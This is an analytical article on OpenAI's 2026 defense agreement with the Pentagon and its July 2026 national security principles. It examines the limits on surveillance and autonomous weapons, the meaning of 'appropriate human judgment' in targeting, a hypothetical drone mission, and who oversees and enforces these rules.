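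The officer's approval may be a weak check. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets. Personnel spent less than a minute reviewing each target and described themselves as a rubber stamp. OpenAI's monitoring might pick up the list of targets, but it would not show how carefully anyone had read it.

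If the model sent the coordinates directly to drones that flew to the target and attacked without further instructions, the red line would prohibit that use, but the contract clause would prohibit it only where law or policy required human control. OpenAI argues that its deal cannot support fully autonomous weapons because they would need edge deployment. This is a good argument about the software that steers the drone, but a model in a data center can still choose the target while the connection lasts.

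### Buying location data on Americans

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. Government agencies can buy them without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to work out from millions of records where individual people live, work and worship. Such data collection was one of the main obstacles in the Anthropic talks. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the Pentagon from collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location data from brokers, and the Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). Michael objected that Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit. That would have been a reasonable objection to a badly drafted ban, but a narrower ban could have exempted recruiting.

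OpenAI's original clause would probably have allowed the Pentagon to buy and analyze location data. It covered only "private information", and the government could argue that openly sold data is not private. It prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring, so a program with some internal rules might have been allowed. It also tied the prohibition to existing legal authorities, under which Pentagon lawyers considered such purchases lawful.

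The March 2 additions are considerably stronger. The Pentagon now understands the contract to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, and the ban extends to the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On a plain reading, an analyst could not buy phone data from a protest in Chicago and ask the model to trace the marchers home, which the original clause might have allowed.

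The difficulty is data that includes Americans by accident. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of the users were American, the military obtained sensitive records on nearly a million Americans. The command could say that it was looking for foreigners and that its tracking of Americans was therefore neither "intentional" nor "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who worked on AI told The Intercept that the qualification was a "get out of jail free card".

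The government has long argued that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching what it already holds. Under that definition, an analyst could later search the prayer-app data for a named American without conducting surveillance. The words "use" and "tracking" in the new clause are a good argument against this reading, but OpenAI has not published definitions of the terms. The March 2 text therefore protects Americans well against a program aimed at them, but much less well against the use of a large foreign dataset that happens to include them.

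### Whether the contract fixes today's laws in place

OpenAI says the government cannot loosen the limits by changing the law, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published clauses don't support this. The only rule in them with a date of issue is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dated January 25, 2023, and that date appears in the sentence on testing, not the one on human control. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. The references to "applicable DoD directives" and "Department policy" are undated.

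If the Pentagon decided in 2027 that a certain class of drone no longer needed human control, it could argue that the weapons clause no longer covered that drone. Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). The unpublished parts of the agreement may have stronger wording. But a sentence tying the agreement to each law as it stood on a given date would reveal nothing about military operations, so it is hard to see why OpenAI would keep it secret.

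### Mulligan's defense of the deal

Mulligan had been a key figure in the talks, and on February 28 Altman asked her to help answer questions from the public on X. She had defended national security programs before, leading the Obama administration's media and policy response in 2013 after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

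Part of her defense was that the deal excluded work under Title 50 of the US Code, which generally governs covert action and the work of agencies such as the NSA and the CIA. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, relayed this on social media. The exclusion would remove some of the most worrying uses, but ordinary military operations come under Title 10 and can look very similar to Title 50 work. The Defense Intelligence Agency does both. Jain said the exclusion would narrow the possible uses without solving the problem.

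On March 2 OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. This goes further than the Title 50 exclusion if it also covers the DIA's Title 10 work. Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data, is not an intelligence agency and could still use the models. Laperruque also asks whether intelligence staff could get access through joint task forces or have another part of the department run tasks for them.

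Mulligan's second argument was wrong. When someone asked whether the Pentagon could use the models to analyze "commercially available data at scale", she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had bought Americans' smartphone location data without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to get location records from a phone company, but the DIA wrote in a memo that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. A declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also described such purchases by the Defense Department. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has investigated them, said it was "a fact" that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed vast amounts of Americans' data for years.

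The questioner wanted to know what the Pentagon might do, and the Pentagon believed it could make these purchases and had done so. No independent court has ruled on whether they are legal, so Mulligan could have argued that the Pentagon should not have this authority, but that would not have answered the question. OpenAI's amendment two days later explicitly addressed commercial data, which would have been unnecessary if the law had already settled the matter.

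Mulligan had also promised a clear and fuller explanation of the terms. She had not provided one by March 3, when she told a critic on X that she did not consider herself "obligated to share contract language". She also wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", but did not say what those safeguards were. Her statement suggests that the NSA's exclusion is a term of the current deal rather than a lasting principle. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reported both remarks.

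Brad Carson, a former under secretary and general counsel of the Army, told the site that he did not believe the NSA exclusion was in the contract. He reasoned that it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as analysis for the war with Iran. He also doubted that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" to compile dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safety regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. His point about "surveillance" does not rest on his word alone, because Laperruque reaches much the same conclusion from the government's past arguments. His doubt about the NSA exclusion is a guess, which the contract could confirm or refute.

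Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department national security lawyer, saw two bad possibilities. OpenAI might know that its red lines are "fake" and have written the contract for publicity, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. He said that only releasing the contract would clear this up.

OpenAI did not release the contract. In March, spokesperson Kate Waters answered The Intercept's questions with links to Altman's earlier statements. In its published explanation, the company said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, citing the safety stack, the contract and existing law. In September, another spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines. Neither spokesperson provided the contract language needed to verify this.

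### The reaction inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were unconvinced, including Leo Gao, who publicly described the contract's guardrails as "not really operative except as window dressing". Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in early March. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security but objected that the company had announced the agreement "without the guardrails defined", which she called a governance concern, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. In posts also reported by Michigan Public (2026), she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation. The timing supports her objection, since OpenAI announced the deal on a Friday and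 had to add its most important surveillance terms the following Monday.

Altman told a staff meeting on March 3 that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology under the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. There is a democratic argument for this, since voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and nobody elects the head of OpenAI. But the arrangement leaves OpenAI with less power than its red lines suggest. The company can decide what its models refuse and whether to keep supplying them, while Hegseth decides which operations they support.

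### What has happened since

The full contract is still secret, and the released amendment is heavily redacted. The clauses that OpenAI chose to publish remain the best evidence of the limits.

The public also knows very little about how the military uses the models. On May 1, the Pentagon announced that it had approved OpenAI and the other companies for Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, an informal name for the most highly classified systems. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The announcements gave no start dates or payments. ChatGPT Mil handles only unclassified work, so it doesn't show how the military uses the models on classified networks. The best-documented wartime use of a language model on those networks involves a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According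 to Poulson, it supported Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, in the war with Iran.

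## The July 2026 principles and what they permit

On July 8, 2026, four months after it amended the classified agreement, OpenAI published a five-page set of principles on the national security and police work it is willing to support. They apply to all such partnerships, including the existing work with the Pentagon. They leave room for an AI system to choose and attack targets within limits set by people, which the February red line on autonomous weapons seemed to rule out.

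OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes how the company wrote the principles. It held listening sessions for staff and involved employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It also brought in David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to help run the process and give his independent judgment. Kris is the only outsider OpenAI mentioned. The company did not describe his advice, so it is unclear how much he changed the principles.

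The company said it published the principles because its defensive work was growing, particularly in cyber and biosecurity. The month before, it had set up cyber defense partnerships with eight countries, including Japan, Germany and Poland, and with European Union institutions. The document's most contentious passages, however, are about the use of force.

### The four principles and the excluded uses

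The first principle is that government uses of AI should benefit people. OpenAI accepts that protecting the public can involve force and intrusions on privacy, and it leaves those choices to governments that answer to their voters and follow the rule of law. The second principle is to give priority to partners who share its values, starting with the United States and its allies. Some allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Their strategic alignment can count in their favor but isn't decisive, so a friendly monarchy could still qualify.

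In the third principle, OpenAI promises to strengthen democratic institutions and avoid concentrating power, mostly by helping lawmakers, courts and auditors understand AI. The fourth is that AI should support human judgment and that people should remain accountable for the outcome. OpenAI recognizes that a person who formally approves each decision may defer to the system or have no time to check it. This was the problem with Lavender, the Israeli targeting system.

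From these principles OpenAI derives four kinds of use it will not support:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions about an identifiable person, such as whether to detain them, without appropriate human judgment and accountability
- the use of force without appropriate human judgment and accountability
- evading the law or oversight, including help with war crimes or with getting around elections and audits

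The surveillance rule is broader than the February contract in some ways. It covers analyzing data as well as collecting it, so an agency could not avoid the rule by arguing that it was only searching records it already held. It also protects foreigners living in a country and prohibits using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights.

But the general ban covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, which leaves much the same gap for purchased location data as the original February clause. The March 2 contract language would be a firmer obstacle to using that data.

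### What "appropriate human judgment" means

OpenAI took this phrase from Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the phrase's ambiguity. Some flexibility is useful, because a gun that defends a ship from missiles may have only seconds to fire, while a drone searching for a parked vehicle may have hours. But an officer can't tell from the word "appropriate" how much judgment is enough.

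The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but they must go through realistic testing, and operators must have clear procedures for switching them off. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more instructions.

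Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Baker was second in command of the Pentagon's policy office when it issued the 2023 directive. The head of that office is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons.

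She also discussed this standard in her April 2026 talk, in which she raised the prospect of AI changing "the targeting cycle". The talk was at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national security. Nextgov reported that she said the country would have to "educate a generation of analysts, of service members, of Foreign Service officers" so that they would still apply appropriate human judgment when working with AI. People need training to know when a system is likely to be wrong. But even a well-trained officer cannot properly check a target in 20 seconds, so the design of the system and the pace of the operation matter as much as training.

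Three months later, OpenAI adopted the Pentagon's phrase as its own test. OpenAI explains in the principles that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the conditions in which they use a system, including the type of target, the area and the length of time. This is close to the directive. OpenAI also says it will consider whether a system allows real judgment "during the act of decision-making". This addition could be demanding, depending on which decision OpenAI means, because a commander may think carefully before launching a weapon and then have no part in choosing what it hits.

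The Pentagon's own standard may soon change. On June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the 2023 directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to be public. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That would matter for OpenAI because the 2023 directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a model in a data center that only ranks targets could fall outside it.

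### Whether the principles loosen the February red line

The July principles do not include the February red line against directing autonomous weapons among their exclusions. Instead, OpenAI rules out systems that choose and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It says targeting work is "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate substantial parts of targeting need "heightened scrutiny", which means considering how close they are to the use of force and whether people can manage them effectively.

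OpenAI also refuses to draw a line between offense and defense, arguing that the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose and context. This is a fair point, since destroying a missile launcher before it fires is an attack but may save a city. Still, OpenAI and Anduril presented their 2024 partnership as defense against drones, whereas under the July principles a project would not need to be defensive.

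OpenAI says that the February restrictions are "consistent with" the principles. They can be, if the principles set minimum restrictions for every customer and the Pentagon contract adds stricter ones. OpenAI could then allow some autonomous targeting in general and still promise the Pentagon's critics that it will do none under that contract. The texts can also be consistent because the published contract clause prohibits only uses that "independently direct" autonomous weapons, and a weapon that stays within a commander's limits is arguably not acting independently.

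On the other reading, the principles permit more. The July text makes an exception for a weapon whose limits a commander has set, which the February red line did not. It also omits the February promise to keep models in the cloud. OpenAI describes the principles as "an evolution in our approach".

The July text is more permissive than the February one, though the two do not contradict each other. As long as the February restrictions remain in the Pentagon contract, they should still apply there. But OpenAI could drop them from the next contract, or leave them out of one with an allied military, without breaking its July principles. Broadband Breakfast confused the two texts in November, when it attributed the ban on directing autonomous weapons to the July principles. The phrase comes from OpenAI's description of the February deal.

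### An example: drones hunting for missile launchers

Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to destroy one type of enemy missile launcher. The drones may attack only within a 10-by-10-kilometer area and a two-hour period. An OpenAI model in a data center examines their video, identifies launchers and sends drones to attack them without anyone approving the individual strikes.

The Department of Defense would classify this as an autonomous weapon system. Under the directive, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is only a type of target. If the drones could attack only one convoy that an operator had selected, the system would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

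That boundary is less firm than it looks. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

The four texts give different answers for the original mission:

| Text | Could the mission go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with testing, legal review and senior approval |
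| February red line | No, because an OpenAI model directs the weapons |
| Published contract clause | Yes, unless law or policy requires human control |
| July 2026 principles | Possibly, after heightened scrutiny |

The mission meets the most concrete conditions in the principles, because the commander has set the type of target, the area and the duration. It is harder to tell whether the commander's decision was "informed". Suppose the system mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a launcher. In a stretch of desert with ten trucks, it would probably make no such mistake. Under the same limits on target type, area and time, the drones could be expected to attack about five civilian trucks if the square included a highway and 5,000 of them passed in those two hours.

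OpenAI would therefore need to know how the system performed in similar terrain, how many civilians were likely to be there and whether the commander had seen those figures. It would also need to know whether an operator could stop a strike in time. One person watching 20 video feeds may not have a real chance to use the stop button. Someone with authority would also have to be accountable for the result.

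The test could fail even earlier if a commander relied on bad information and set careful limits around the wrong area. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) cites a September CNN story that the US military had nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of an inaccurate intelligence report written by AI.

Under a reasonable reading of the principles, OpenAI could approve the desert mission after good testing and should refuse the highway one. The principles give little guidance on missions between those extremes because they don't specify an acceptable error rate, a maximum area or a minimum time for human review. Two conscientious reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

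### Who applies the principles

OpenAI says that it will have "a set process" for applying the principles and that its decisions will become precedents, as in a common law system. But courts usually publish their rulings, and judges are supposed to have no stake in the case, whereas OpenAI will be deciding whether to accept its own contracts. The principles do not specify who decides or give anyone a right of appeal, and no outside body has the power to overrule the company.

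OpenAI promises to share the precedents with "the company", as far as law and security allow, but makes no such promise to the public. Sharing them with staff has some value, since some employees had openly opposed the February deal. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an operation but a weaker reason to withhold every decision, because OpenAI could publish a short summary that left out the customer and the place.

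OpenAI may also have trouble enforcing its principles once the military depends on its models. Under the principles, it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a partner keeps departing from them. But NSPM-11 tells agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy. It is not public whether OpenAI's contract requires this approval. If it does, OpenAI could conclude that the Pentagon had violated the principles and still need the government's permission to switch the model off.

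OpenAI has described its role in overseeing government use of AI in different ways. In a letter to Amnesty International dated May 12, OpenAI (2026) said that staff working inside the department "will provide oversight" and that it would "work with the Department to remediate" any violation it found. It also repeated the three red lines without exceptions and said that the agreement included them. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in the principles that it was "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". The statements can be reconciled if the staff watch for misuse and public bodies judge it, but the safeguard then depends on those bodies having access and expertise.

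In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced $5 million in training, technical support and OpenAI product credits for oversight bodies over the next year. The company will also test tools that let authorized reviewers examine officials' prompts, the model's responses and the other software the model used. For the drone mission, such records could show whether the model had flagged a truck as doubtful before the strike. The oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings.

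A small team of inspectors can't read millions of exchanges by hand, so this is a sensible use of the company's expertise. But the program gives the inspectors no new legal powers, and only authorized officials will have access to the findings. Some of the $5 million will come as credits for OpenAI's products, so the inspectors may come to rely on the company whose models they are examining. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would reduce that risk.

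Congress could make some of these limits binding. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it did not endorse a particular bill in the July announcement. By then, a Senate panel had approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, and a House committee had passed a more limited version that deferred more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which military uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate.

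Inside OpenAI, some of this work falls to Sarah Yager, who became its first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026. OpenAI approached her shortly after it signed the classified agreement. Forlini reported in October that Yager hesitated because she suspected the job might be a "branding exercise", but took it after talking to employees. Yager said she had since brought in international experts to test the models with prompts about high-stakes military situations, and that engineers had adjusted the models in response. The aim was for the models to respond appropriately to questions about agreements such as the Geneva Conventions.

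Her account is evidence that she has some influence on how the models behave, but it does not show that she can stop a contract. She gave no figures for how much the answers improved. She also said military targeting and autonomous weapons keep her up at night. She wants human rights law to be the baseline for the industry, and said, "I do not want an AI company telling me what is good." The principles rule out war crimes and gross violations of human rights, but they let OpenAI decide how much human judgment is appropriate in a lawful attack.

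Outside critics have said much less about the principles than about the February contract. They have had little to examine, because OpenAI has not publicly identified any use it has approved or refused under the principles. Publishing even one anonymized decision about a targeting system would give outsiders a better idea of what "heightened scrutiny" involves.
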